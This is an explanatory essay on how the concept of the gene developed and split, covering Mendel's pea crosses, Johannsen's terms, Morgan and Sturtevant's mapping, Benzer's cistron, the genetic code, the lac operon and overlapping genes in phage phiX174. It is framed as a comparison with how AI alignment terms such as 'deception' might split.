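# How the gene concept split under molecular biology, and whether AI alignment terms may split too

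## What did "gene" mean before anyone knew what it was made of?

A gene is a unit of heredity that parents pass to their offspring and that affects traits such as seed shape or eye colour. Biologists have used the word since 1909 and have changed its meaning more than once. Their history bears on what happens to a scientific term when research goes beyond its original meaning. Scientists may converge on one definition, as chemists did when they defined elements by atomic number. They may drop the term, as they dropped "phlogiston". Or the term may split into several working concepts, each with its own rule for deciding what counts as a case, and these concepts pick out different things. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, need to know which outcome to expect because they rely on words taken from ordinary speech, such as "deception" and "goal".

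Philosophers of science consider it normal for concepts to shift somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* describes most scientific concepts as "in flux", and adds that when the projects involving a concept diversify, it may have several related meanings at once, each fairly exact in its own setting and vague at the borders. For about the first thirty years, however, geneticists seemed to have a single concept of the gene, though they knew almost nothing about genes themselves.

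### Mendel's inference from peas

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Moravia (now in the Czech Republic), crossed pea plants for eight years and published his results in 1866. He describes the work in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*, translated into English by Abbott and Fairbanks (2016). He obtained 34 varieties from seed suppliers, grew them for two years to check that they bred true, and kept 22. He then chose seven characters that came in two distinct forms. He left out differences of "more or less" because he could not sort the plants by them with certainty.

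Seed shape was one of the seven traits. Mendel fertilised plants from a round-seeded variety with pollen from a wrinkled one, and vice versa. Both crosses produced hybrids with round seeds. He called the round form dominant and the wrinkled form recessive, because it receded in the hybrid. He then let the hybrids fertilise themselves. The 253 hybrid plants bore 7,324 seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The wrinkled form had reappeared unchanged, and no seeds were intermediate in shape.

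The following year he raised 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 193 bore only round seeds, and 372 bore both round and wrinkled seeds, again at 3 to 1. So the round seeds, which looked alike, were of two kinds, and the ratio of 3 to 1 was really 1 to 2 to 1, with one part that bred true for round, two parts hybrid, and one part that bred true for wrinkled.

Mendel explained the numbers by supposing that a hybrid makes two kinds of gamete, as biologists now call egg and pollen cells, in equal numbers. One kind is for round seeds and the other for wrinkled, and chance decides which pollen cell meets which egg cell. Four pairings are then equally likely: round with round, round with wrinkled, wrinkled with round, and wrinkled with wrinkled. The first three produce a round seed and the last a wrinkled one, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1. Of the three round seeds, only the one from round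 with round breeds true, so about 188 of the 565 plants should have bred true, and Mendel counted 193.

Mendel had devised his supposition to fit his earlier results, so those results were weak evidence for it, and he tested it on a new cross. He took plants that were hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour (yellow is dominant over green) and fertilised them with pollen from plants that bred true for wrinkled green seeds. This pollen carried only recessive characters, so each seed's appearance showed which kind of egg cell the hybrid had made. If the supposition was right, four kinds of seed should appear in equal numbers. He obtained 31 round yellow, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow and 26 wrinkled green. These nearly equal numbers supported his supposition and also showed that shape and colour are inherited independently of each other.

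How much Mendel claimed about the causes of all this is disputed. Portin and Wilkins (2017), in *The Evolving Definition of the Term "Gene"*, hold that he undoubtedly thought of the carriers of heredity as material, and they take his letter symbols to stand for physical factors. His text supports the first claim better than the second. He first uses the letter A for a character, and later for a kind of gamete as well. He writes of "elements" in the cells only in his concluding remarks, where he says that their material nature and arrangement govern how a plant develops. He also hypothesizes there, with few reliable data, that the differing elements of a hybrid stay together while the plant grows and separate when it forms its gametes. He does not write that every plant has two copies of every element, as later geneticists would. In his account only the elements that differ separate, and he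 wrote a true-breeding plant as A, where a modern textbook has AA.

Scholars also disagree about Mendel's aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was asking what part hybrids play in evolution, not looking for laws of heredity, and he left it to experiment to show whether the regularities he found in garden peas held in other plants. Ellis and van Dijk (2023) argue in *Mendel’s terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics* that he set out to give a quantitative theory of inheritance. Mendel himself wrote of a law for the formation and development of hybrids, so he clearly wanted a law, though one narrower than a law of heredity in general. He also reported an exception to the pea ratio. In a cross between two species of bean, only one of 31 flowering plants had white flowers, when the ratio predicted about one in four. He suggested that the colour might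 be a compound of several independent characters, so that white would appear in one plant in 16 if there were two characters and one in 64 if there were three. He called this a mere supposition, but later geneticists also made a habit of dividing a character into several to keep the expected ratio.

### Johannsen's word

In 1900 the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported results like Mendel's and drew attention to his paper. Their readers took his ratios as the basis of heredity in general. William Bateson, the English biologist who named genetics, wrote of "factors" in the gametes and of "allelomorphs", the alternative forms in which a character occurs. Geneticists later shortened "allelomorph" to "allele" and used it for the alternative versions of a gene, such as one for round seeds and another for wrinkled. *Gene* (Griffiths and Stotz 2008) points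 out that some of the earliest Mendelians did not clearly distinguish the character they could see from the factor they supposed was behind it.

Wilhelm Johannsen, a Danish botanist, drew that distinction in 1909 and introduced the terms for it. De Vries had called his hypothetical particle of heredity a "pangen", after Darwin's theory of pangenesis, which held that cells throughout the body shed particles that collect in the sexual organs. Johannsen shortened the word to "gen", as *100 years of the theory of the gene* recounts, because he wanted to free it from that theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation, he meant the new word to convey only a "simple idea", that something in the gametes helps determine what the organism that grows from them will be like. He deliberately took no position on what that something was made of.

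He went further and called the word "completely free from any hypothesis" (the historian Evelyn Fox Keller's translation, quoted in *Queer Genes*). This was not quite true, since the same sentence describes the determiners of characteristics as "unique, separate, and thereby independent", a claim that a cross could prove wrong. Even the most cautious definition of the gene thus assumed that heredity comes in countable units.

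Johannsen's other two terms, phenotype and genotype, came from his work on beans. He bred "pure lines", each descended by self-fertilisation from a single plant, and selected the largest or smallest seeds within a line. He concluded that variation within a line comes from growing conditions and does not change the line's type, while differences between lines persist from one generation to the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* explains, he at first used "phenotype" for a statistical quantity, the average around which a measured character varies. Biologists later applied the word to the observable traits of a single organism. The genotype is the hereditary constitution of the gametes or the fertilised egg, meaning the sum of the genes.

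A phenotype results from a genotype together with an environment, and only the genotype passes to the next generation. Beans with the same genotype may therefore differ in size, and equal size doesn't show that two beans share a genotype. This distinction let Johannsen redefine heredity as "the presence of identical genes in ancestors and descendants", without mentioning resemblance.

Under this scheme, a gene could be detected only through a difference between organisms. A breeder could not observe the gene for round seeds, only that two plants differed in seed shape and that the difference followed Mendel's ratios. Geneticists soon found that many genes influence any one character and that most genes influence many characters. The only causal claim they could defend was that a difference in a gene, other things equal, makes a difference to a trait. Johannsen was impatient with colleagues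 who assumed one unit in the gamete for each character of the organism. In a later paper, *Some remarks concerning units in heredity*, he compared them to earlier chemists who thought yellowness, hardness and combustibility were separate principles residing in sulphur. Roll-Hansen (2014), in *The holist tradition in twentieth century genetics*, argues that Johannsen's view of the genotype as a whole provided a basis for later critics who thought geneticists made too much of the single gene.

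The method was circular. The American geneticist William Castle crossed hooded rats and got results that seemed to show alleles contaminating one another while they shared a cell, which would have meant that Mendel's factors were not constant. According to Griffiths and Stotz, the debate that followed made geneticists confront the fact that they recognised a single factor by its effect on a single character, and a single character by whether it behaved as though one factor controlled it. They solved the problem by stipulating that one gene controls a trait if the trait follows Mendel's ratios. Otherwise several genes do, and the investigator should divide the trait into simpler ones until the ratios appear. A trait that varies continuously, such as height, counts as the effect of many genes with small, equal contributions.

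This made the concept useful because it gave every breeder the same rule for analysing a cross, though a critic could say it also made the theory immune to evidence. The resulting classical gene is a unit that geneticists infer from crosses and know only by the difference it makes to a trait.

### From crosses to a map

Chromosomes are threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, visible under a microscope as a cell divides. In 1902 and 1903 the German biologist Theodor Boveri and the American Walter Sutton connected them with Mendel's factors. Each chromosome remains distinct from one division to the next. Chromosomes come in pairs, and each gamete receives one member of every pair. Mendel's factors must be distributed the same way to produce his ratios.

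If genes lie on chromosomes, then genes on the same chromosome should be inherited together, contrary to Mendel's rule of independence. Geneticists call this linkage. Bateson and his colleagues found an example in the sweet pea in 1905. R. H. Lock, a British botanist, suggested in a 1906 textbook that the genes concerned might sit on one chromosome. Historians long credited this idea to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who proposed it in 1910.

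The evidence in Morgan's laboratory came from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in which he had found several mutants. A mutation then meant a sudden, heritable change in a gene, which geneticists noticed because it altered a trait. When Morgan crossed his mutants, he found only partial linkage, with two characters staying together in more than the half of cases that independence predicts, but not in all. He explained this by crossing over, in which paired chromosomes exchange corresponding segments while gametes form. A gamete may then carry a recombination, a combination of alleles that neither of the parent's two chromosomes had. Morgan could point to a visible counterpart in the cross-shaped junctions between paired chromosomes that the Belgian cytologist Frans Alfons Janssens had described in a salamander in 1909.

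Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant turned this into a way to measure the distance between genes. If a crossover can occur anywhere along a chromosome, it will separate two distant genes more often than two close ones, so the percentage of recombinant offspring can serve as the measure.

In an invented example, a female fly has the alleles A, B and C on one chromosome and a, b and c on its partner. A breeder raises 1,000 of her offspring and, for each pair of genes, counts those that inherited a new combination from her, such as A with b.

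| Pair of genes | Recombinants among 1,000 offspring | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 10% |
| B and C | 50 | 5% |
| A and C | 140 | 14% |

A and C recombine most often, so they lie farthest apart, with B between them. The two shorter distances add up to 15 per cent, not the 14 per cent found between A and C, because in five of the flies the chromosomes crossed over twice, once on each side of B. The second exchange brought A and C back together, so these five flies count in the first and second rows but not in the third: 100 + 50 − (2 × 5) = 140.

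The breeder now finds a fourth gene, D, which recombines with B in 3 per cent of offspring and with C in 8 per cent. Since 8 is 3 plus 5, D must lie 3 units from B on the side away from C, which puts it between A and B. D should therefore recombine with A in about 7 per cent of offspring. The breeder can predict this from the map before making the cross, but couldn't predict it from a list of unrelated frequencies.

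Sturtevant published the first map in 1913, with six genes of the fly's X chromosome in a line. The linear order was a finding, because recombination frequencies need not have fitted on a line. Further evidence tied the line to the chromosome. Morgan's lab found four groups of linked genes in *Drosophila*, which has four pairs of chromosomes. Calvin Bridges showed in 1916 that when certain genes failed to separate normally, a pair of chromosomes had failed to separate too. By the 1930s geneticists could match places on the map with visible bands on the giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of fly larvae.

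Still, a gene on the map was a point without length or chemistry. In *The Theory of the Gene*, Morgan (1917) defended the concept against biologists in other fields, among whom this way of analysing heredity had aroused "a certain amount of antagonism", but he did not claim to know what genes were. In the lecture for his 1933 Nobel Prize, he said that geneticists did not agree whether genes were real or fictitious, and that for their experiments it did "not make the slightest difference". Griffiths and Stotz describe the gene of this period as having a dual identity, as both a quantity in a calculation and a supposed particle in the cell.

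Hermann Muller, another student of Morgan's, cared a great deal about the gene as a physical particle. He argued in 1922 that a gene must be able to copy itself, affect the rest of the cell, and mutate without losing those two abilities. In 1927 he showed that X-rays cause mutations, and he used this effect to make the first estimates of a gene's size. His approach offered a way to study genes without relying on the traits of offspring, which raised the possibility that the particle would turn out to differ from the quantity geneticists used in their calculations.

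### Four criteria for one unit

By the early 1930s geneticists had four ways to say what a single gene is. Portin (2002), in *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, sets them out:

- **Transmission.** A gene is what passes whole from parent to offspring, with each gamete receiving one copy.
- **Recombination.** A gene is the smallest piece that crossing over can separate from its neighbours. Crossovers fall between genes, like cuts between the beads on a string.
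- **Mutation.** A gene is what changes when a mutation occurs, and it changes as one unit.
- **Function.** A gene is what does one job in the organism. The test uses two recessive mutations with the same effect on a trait. The breeder produces an animal that has one mutation on one chromosome and the other on the partner chromosome. If the animal is normal, each chromosome supplies what the other lacks, and the mutations are in different genes. If it shows the mutant trait, they are in the same gene.

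Geneticists believed that all four criteria picked out the same unit. They had no empirical evidence for this, according to Portin and Wilkins, but they had reasons to find the belief comfortable. For example, Muller found that the number of mutations rises in proportion to the dose of X-rays. Since radiation comes in discrete packets, it seemed natural that the hereditary material should too. This is an argument for units of some kind, but it does not show that the unit that mutates is also the unit that crossing over leaves intact.

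The criteria were also not independent of one another. Portin notes that nobody can observe recombination without transmission, or transmission without the function that makes a trait visible. Their agreement was also partly a matter of definition. Classical geneticists understood recombination as the exchange of an allele of one gene for an allele of another, which ruled out recombination inside a gene. They understood mutation as a change in the intrinsic nature of one gene. When a gene had a different effect only because it had moved along the chromosome, they classified the case separately, as a "position effect".

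Richard Goldschmidt, a leading geneticist, would not accept that separation. He pointed out that nobody had direct evidence of distinct parts of the chromosome that matched single genes, and he suggested that mutations and position effects were smaller and larger changes in chromosome structure. In his view, there were units of function of many sizes but no genes in the classical sense. Most of his colleagues found this unacceptable. He was asking them to give up the concept on which their working method and growing map were based.

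A case in which two criteria gave different results would have settled the matter. For example, two mutations might fail the test of function, and so belong to one gene, yet still be separable by crossing over. Such a crossover would be very rare, so a breeder would need a great many offspring to catch one. The first reports came from fruit flies in 1940 and 1941, and in the following decade Seymour Benzer separated the criteria one by one, working with viruses that infect bacteria.

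## How did the gene become a stretch of DNA?

In 1940 and 1941 the American geneticists Clarence Oliver and Edward Lewis each reported crossing over inside a single gene of the fruit fly. Geneticists came to call the mutations involved "pseudo-alleles", which let them treat these cases as exceptions to the rule that crossing over happens only between genes. They abandoned the rule over the next twenty years, as biochemists found out what genes are made of and Seymour Benzer found an organism with so many offspring that he could routinely observe crossing over inside a gene.

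### From enzymes to DNA

Function was the vaguest of the four classical criteria, because nobody knew what a gene does. Archibald Garrod, an English physician, had found in 1908 that some disorders of human metabolism follow Mendel's ratios, which suggested a link between genes and the body's chemistry. George Beadle and Edward Tatum made the link precise in 1941 with the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. Normal mould can live on a few simple nutrients because it makes nearly all its own vitamins and amino acids. Beadle and Tatum exposed the mould to X-rays, grew its descendants on rich food, and moved samples to food that lacked particular substances. A strain that grew only when it received a certain vitamin had lost the ability to make that vitamin. Crosses with normal mould showed whether a change in a single gene was responsible.

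Cells make such substances in steps, and each step needs its own enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction. Suppose the mould turns substance X into Y, and Y into a vitamin. A mutant that grows when given Y but not X lacks the first enzyme, and one that grows only when given the vitamin lacks the second. Beadle and Tatum hypothesised that each gene is responsible for making one enzyme ("one gene, one enzyme"). Portin regards this hypothesis as the culmination of the classical view, since the unit of function now had a definite product, but it did not explain what the gene itself was.

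Chromosomes consist mainly of protein and DNA (deoxyribonucleic acid), so these were the two candidates for the genetic material. The first strong evidence for DNA came from bacteria. In 1928 Frederick Griffith found that dead bacteria, injected into mice along with living bacteria of a different type, could turn the living ones into their own type, and that the change was heritable. By 1932 other researchers could produce the change in a test tube with a cell-free extract. Oswald Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute isolated the active substance from such an extract and reported in 1944 that it was DNA. The experiment tested DNA's role directly, by adding it to bacteria and observing a heritable change, but Portin and Wilkins estimate that the conclusion took nearly a decade to win general acceptance.

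They credit a 1952 experiment with persuading the rest of the field. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase worked with phages, viruses that infect bacteria and consist of a protein coat around DNA. They marked the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the phages attach to bacteria, and tore off the coats in a kitchen blender. Most of the sulphur came away with the coats, while most of the phosphorus had entered the cells, which went on to produce new phages. The separation was imperfect, so this experiment alone could not rule out that some protein also played a part, but it agreed with Avery's result using a different organism and method.

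In April 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a structure for DNA, drawing on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin, Maurice Wilkins and their co-workers. Two chains wind around each other in a double helix. Each has a backbone of sugar and phosphate that carries a row of bases. The four kinds of base are adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). A on one chain always pairs with T on the other, and G with C, so the sequence of either chain determines the sequence of the other. If the two chains separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, producing two identical helices.

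The pairing rule explained how a gene can mutate and still copy itself, as Muller had said it must. The rule works for any order of bases, so a cell copies an altered sequence as easily as the old one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that DNA does not copy itself unaided, because the process requires many enzymes and other molecules. The pairing rule also did not show where on the chain one gene ends and the next begins.

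### Benzer's two tests

In 1954 the American geneticist Lewis Stadler complained that geneticists claimed more about genes than their experiments could support. *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene* (Doermann, 1971) quotes him at length. Stadler wanted an operational definition, one that states the test for whether the term applies. He argued that, by that standard, a gene is the smallest segment of the chromosome that consistently goes with a particular genetic effect. Geneticists could not call it indivisible, he reasoned, because no experiment can prove that it cannot be divided further.

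Benzer, a physicist turned biologist at Purdue University, was already developing the experiments Stadler called for. They required very large numbers of offspring because, as Benzer explained in *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955), a breeder who finds no recombinants between two mutations has shown only that they lie close together. Phages multiply by the million, but a researcher still needs a way to pick out the rare recombinants.

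The phage T4 grows in two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, B and K, but Benzer discovered by accident that its rII mutants grow only in B. This let him grow two rII mutants together in B, where they could recombine, and then spread their offspring on K. Only offspring that had combined the undamaged parts of both parents could grow there. *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure* (Benzer, 1959) says the method was sensitive enough to separate mutations at neighbouring positions on the DNA.

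Benzer also used strain K for the test of function, in the form that Lewis had devised for fruit flies:

1. He infected K with two mutants at once, so that each cell received both. Geneticists call this the *trans* arrangement, with one mutation on each phage chromosome.
2. He observed whether the phages multiplied and burst the cells, which they should do only if the two mutations damage different functions.
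3. As a control, he built a phage that carried both mutations and put it into K together with a standard phage. This is the *cis* arrangement, with both mutations on one chromosome.
4. He compared the two. Both arrangements contain the same mutations and the same undamaged stretches of DNA, distributed differently between the two phages.

The control matters because two mutants might fail together for some other reason, such as one of them making something harmful. In that case the *cis* arrangement should also fail, but it never did.

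| The two mutations | *Cis* (control) | *Trans* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in group A | Growth | Almost none | Same unit of function |
| Both in group B | Growth | Almost none | Same unit of function |
| One in A, one in B | Growth | Growth | Different units of function |

The mutants fell into two groups, A and B, apart from a few that lacked both functions. Benzer called the unit that this test identifies a "cistron", from *cis* and *trans*. On the map he had made by recombination, every mutation in group A lay to the left of a certain point and every mutation in group B to the right. A cistron was thus a definite segment of the map, even though the test of function did not require its mutations to lie together.

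### Three units where there had been one

Benzer now had two independent tests, so he could look for pairs of mutations on which they disagreed. He gives an example of each kind. The mutations r164 and r638 lie so close together that they hardly ever recombine, which makes them nearly inseparable by the old standard of crossing over. Yet when both mutants infected K, the cells burst readily, so the mutations belong to different cistrons. When r164 and r168 infected K together, almost no cells burst, so these two mutations belong to the same cistron. Yet in strain B, most cells infected with both produced standard phages by recombination. This second pair shows that crossing over can divide a unit of function, which classical geneticists had ruled out by definition.

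Benzer also named units for the other two criteria, recombination and mutation. The "recon" is the smallest element that recombination can exchange but not divide. The "muton" is the smallest element whose alteration can produce a mutant. A single cistron contained many of both. Doermann reports that Benzer eventually mapped more than 2,400 mutants in the two cistrons and assigned them to 308 sites. One site accounted for 517 of about 1,600 spontaneous mutants, while many others turned up only once or twice. Benzer estimated from the number of rare sites that at least 120 more remained to be found.

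He also asked whether the parts inside a gene form a line, as genes do along a chromosome, or are grouped without fixed connections, like a pack of cards. He used mutants that had lost or altered a whole stretch of the region. Two such mutants can produce a standard phage only if their damaged stretches do not overlap, so crossing them tests for overlap. If the parts form a line, the mutants can be listed by where their damage begins, and any later mutants that one overlaps with will come directly after it, without gaps. A pack of cards could not produce a pattern in which one mutant overlaps with two others that do not overlap with each other.

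Benzer crossed 19 mutants in every combination and found an order that worked. He then calculated how easily meaningless data could have passed the same test. For *n* mutants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosses, and hence 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible patterns of yes and no. Of these, *n*! fit a line in the order given (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and the investigator may try up to *n*! orders. The chance of a fit is therefore at most

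(*n*!)² / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

which for 19 mutants is about 1 in 10^17. A larger set of 145 mutants also fitted a line. Benzer did not take this as proof that no other structure was possible. The calculation excludes random data, and he acknowledged that a side branch on the map might still have gone unnoticed.

His two groups were also clean partly because of the mutants he chose. He had left out "leaky" mutants, which can grow a little in K, and he thought this was perhaps part of the reason he had no trouble with partial results in the test of function. Such results had caused difficulty in other organisms and with some leaky rII mutants. Even an operational definition leaves borderline cases when the test gives a weak result.

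### From the cistron to the code

Doermann notes that nobody had identified the proteins that the two rII cistrons produce. Benzer's map showed that a gene has many parts in a row, but biologists could not use it to connect those parts to a product. A protein consists of one or more polypeptides, which are chains of amino acids. In the early 1950s Frederick Sanger worked out the order of amino acids in insulin, so biologists knew that a protein has a definite sequence. Crick proposed in 1958 that the order of bases in DNA is a code for the order of amino acids, and that the chain then folds into its working shape by itself.

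If he was right, the order of mutations within a gene should match the order of the changes they cause in the polypeptide, a match biologists call colinearity. Charles Yanofsky's group tested this on tryptophan synthetase, the enzyme *E. coli* uses to make the amino acid tryptophan. They mapped mutations by recombination, found which amino acid each one had altered, and reported in 1964 that the two orders matched. Anand Sarabhai and colleagues found the same match that year in a coat protein of T4.

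Tryptophan synthetase also provided a counterexample to "one gene, one enzyme". The enzyme consists of two different polypeptides, and Yanofsky's group found that each had its own cistron, which contained all the mutations affecting it. One enzyme therefore needed two genes, and geneticists changed the slogan to "one cistron, one polypeptide".

To make a polypeptide, a cell first copies the gene into RNA (ribonucleic acid), a molecule related to DNA that has the base uracil (U) in place of thymine. Biologists at first supposed that each gene produced its own kind of ribosome, the RNA-containing particle on which cells assemble proteins. If so, a bacterium infected by a phage should make many new ribosomes to produce the phage's proteins, but Seymour Cohen had already found in 1948 that net RNA production stops after infection. Later experiments detected a small amount of new RNA that broke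 down within minutes and had a mix of bases like that of the phage's DNA, not that of the bacterium's ribosomes. In 1961 Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson confirmed that this short-lived RNA directs the making of phage protein. Jacob and Jacques Monod named it messenger RNA.

How the message is read became clear from Benzer's own material. In 1961 Crick, Brenner and two colleagues worked on a small part of the B cistron with chemicals that add a base to DNA or remove one. They reasoned that if a cell reads bases in groups of three from a fixed starting point, one extra base will upset every group after it, and the removal of a base further along will put the later groups right again. An invented sequence shows the effect:

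| Change | How the cell reads it |
|---|---|
| None | CAT CAT CAT CAT CAT |
| G added after the first group | CAT GCA TCA TCA TCA T |
| An A then removed from the third group | CAT GCA TCT CAT CAT |

The addition shifts the reading frame, which is one of the three ways to divide a strand of bases into triplets. The removal restores the frame, so only two triplets in the middle remain wrong, and the protein can often still work.

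Crick's group started with one mutant and found 20 offspring that had regained the ability to grow in K. In at least 18 of them, the original mutation was still present and a second one nearby compensated for it. The group labelled the first mutation plus and the second minus, without knowing which one added a base and which removed one. All 14 phages that combined two mutations of the same sign were still defective. Of the 34 that combined a plus with a minus, 25 grew in K, and the positions of the nine failures suggested that in certain places the shifted frame produced a triplet the cell could not use. All six phages that combined three mutations of the same sign grew in K, as expected if the cell reads bases in threes, because three additions or three removals leave the later groups in their proper frame.

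This was an inference from how the phage grew, made without examining the protein. It implied that a phage with one plus and one minus mutation should make a protein in which the whole run of amino acids between the two sites has changed. George Streisinger's team confirmed this prediction with lysozyme, a T4 enzyme they could isolate in sufficient quantity.

Biochemists found out what the triplets stand for. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put RNA whose only base was uracil into a cell extract that could make protein. The extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine, so the triplet UUU must stand for phenylalanine. By 1967 several laboratories had completed the table of these triplets, or codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, and most amino acids have more than one codon.

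### One gene, one messenger, one polypeptide

By the early 1960s, geneticists could define a gene as a continuous stretch of DNA that codes for one polypeptide. The cell transcribes the stretch into a messenger RNA, and ribosomes translate it, codon by codon, into a chain of amino acids. Philosophers of biology now call this the classical molecular gene. Portin and Wilkins sum it up as "one gene—one mRNA—one polypeptide" and observe that most geneticists still use this definition.

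Only "cistron" gained some currency among Benzer's three terms, probably because Yanofsky's group also showed that the recon and the muton are both a single base pair in the DNA, which already had a name. The cistron turned out to be the stretch that codes for a polypeptide, and most geneticists were content to call that a gene. Portin treats the two words as synonyms but would reserve "cistron" for cases with evidence from the *cis-trans* test or from biochemistry. Many biologists don't make even this distinction. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* calls Benzer's two cistrons genes, and a heading in LibreTexts' *Fundamental Properties of Genes* says that the *cis-trans* test "defines a cistron, which is a gene".

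Geneticists had assumed that the units of function, recombination and mutation were the same, but Benzer showed that they differ greatly in size. The term began to split, and geneticists could have kept three kinds of gene. Instead, they kept the word for the unit of function and gave up the claim that a gene is also the smallest thing that can recombine or mutate.

They could do this without discarding earlier work, because DNA explained why the older methods had succeeded. Recombination maps are linear because DNA is linear. Genes seemed indivisible to fly breeders because each is such a small part of a chromosome that a crossover seldom falls inside it. A mutation seemed to change a gene as a whole because one altered base can disable the entire polypeptide. The test of function works because two damaged copies in one cell can compensate for each other if each still codes for the polypeptide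 that the other has lost. Geneticists who relied on crosses and biochemists who studied proteins could now treat their results as evidence about the same stretch of DNA.

The agreement affected how biologists organised their knowledge. They gave each gene a name and a function, assuming that every gene has one job (Seringhaus and Gerstein, 2008). However, most of the evidence for the new definition came from bacteria and their viruses. Biologists could not isolate an animal gene and examine its DNA until the 1970s, and they had little reason to suspect that the gene would not be continuous.

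## Which discoveries broke the rule of one gene, one protein?

The definition of the early 1960s combined several claims: a gene is continuous, shares no bases with any other gene, has its own messenger and gives one polypeptide. Biologists knew of one kind of exception almost from the start. As Gerstein, Bruce and colleagues point out in *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (2007), some genes never code for protein, only for RNA that does a job in the cell itself, such as the RNA in ribosomes. Biologists could easily accommodate these genes by changing "polypeptide" to "product" and leaving the rest of the definition alone. Between 1960 and the 1980s, however, they also found exceptions to all the other claims.

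### Regulation and the lac operon

The bacterium *E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, by making β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits the sugar, and a permease, a protein that lets the sugar into the cell. It also makes an acetylase, a third protein that it can do without. It makes all three only when lactose or a similar sugar is present. Stephen Busby of the University of Birmingham recalls in The Scientist's *The lac Operon* that biologists had assumed the enzyme was always in the cell and only its activity changed.

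François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, looked for the control in the genes instead. Their mutants showed that each protein has a gene of its own, and Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, part of a genetics textbook, adds that the three genes lie very close together. So far the lactose system fitted the definition. The difficulty came from "constitutive" mutants, which make the proteins whether or not lactose is present. Some of these had a fault in a fourth gene, *i*, which codes for none of the three proteins. Jacob and Monod concluded that *i* makes a repressor, a substance that keeps the other genes switched off. They called *i* a regulatory gene and the other three structural genes. Their model, which they set out in full in 1961, works like this:

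1. The cell makes the repressor all the time.
2. When there is no lactose, the repressor binds to the operator, a short stretch of DNA beside the structural genes, and the cell cannot transcribe them.
3. When lactose enters the cell, the sugar or a substance derived from it binds to the repressor, which then lets go of the operator.
4. The cell transcribes the structural genes into a single messenger, and ribosomes make the separate proteins from it.

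Jacob and Monod called the operator and the genes it controls an operon.

The regulatory gene was unusual only in its function. Its product moves through the cell, so one working copy of *i* can control structural genes on another piece of DNA. The operator was a more unusual case. In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) reasoned that if the repressor acts by binding to an operator, some mutations should damage the binding site. The genes next to a damaged operator would then stay on permanently, but genes on a different DNA molecule with an intact operator would still respond to lactose.

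To test this, Jacob and colleagues used bacteria with two copies of the region, one on the chromosome and the other on a sex factor, a piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. To tell which copy was active, they gave one of them an allele of the β-galactosidase gene that makes a defective enzyme, which they could measure separately with an immunological method. As predicted, the alleles on the same DNA molecule as the mutated operator were active without lactose, while those on the other molecule still required it. They concluded that the operator is a genetic element that makes no product able to move through the cell.

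An operator mutation is heritable, has a definite place on the genetic map and changes what the bacterium does, so Morgan would have had good reason to call the operator a gene. The operator is not a gene under the 1960s definition, however, because it doesn't code for anything.

Benzer's test of function does not settle the matter either. The Paris group predicted that some mutations would shut down the whole operon, so that the cell could make neither β-galactosidase nor permease from that copy. Such a mutation cannot compensate for a fault in either gene, so the test would place it in the same cistron as each of them. Yet the two genes compensate for each other and therefore count as different cistrons. The group isolated mutants that behaved this way. Benzer's test works when each mutation damages one product, but not when a mutation acts on a whole group of genes.

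Jacob and colleagues kept the concept of the gene and described the operon as a level of organisation between the "classical gene" and the chromosome. They used "gene" for the structural and regulatory genes and gave the controlling stretches of DNA new names. In 1964 Jacob and Monod added the promoter, where RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes DNA, attaches.

Biologists had not settled whether promoters and operators are part of the gene. Defining a gene as only coding DNA leaves them out, but a gene without a promoter produces nothing in a cell. Gerstein and colleagues quote a textbook that includes them by defining a gene as the entire sequence necessary for making a functional polypeptide or RNA. Under that definition, the lac promoter and operator each belong to three genes, so the genes overlap.

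In animal cells it is harder to say which DNA belongs to a gene, because many genes depend on enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase transcription and may lie very far away along the chromosome. Enhancers can act at that distance because the DNA folds and brings them close to the gene. A gene may have several enhancers, and an enhancer may serve several genes. If enhancers belong to the gene, then a gene is a set of scattered pieces, some shared with other genes, and unrelated genes may lie between them. If they don't, a mutation can be inherited in Mendel's ratios and change a trait without being in any gene. Both definitions fit the experiments. The 1960s definition had assumed that the DNA responsible for a trait begins and ends in the same places as the DNA that codes for a protein.

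### One stretch of DNA read twice

Regulation blurred the edges of genes, but the coding stretches still lay side by side, each with its own bases. The phage ΦX174 provided the first clear exception. Its DNA is a single strand in a closed circle, and Sanger, Air and colleagues (1977), in *Nucleotide sequence of bacteriophage phi X174 DNA*, determined nearly the whole order of its bases, about 5,375 in all. (Biology Pages, an online textbook, gives the corrected length of 5,386.)

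The phage's 5,375 bases are too few to encode the proteins of its nine known genes if the cell reads each base only once. Three bases code for one amino acid, so 5,375 bases can specify at most 1,791 amino acids. The proteins contain about 1,900, which would take about 5,700 bases, not counting those needed for stop signals or regulation.

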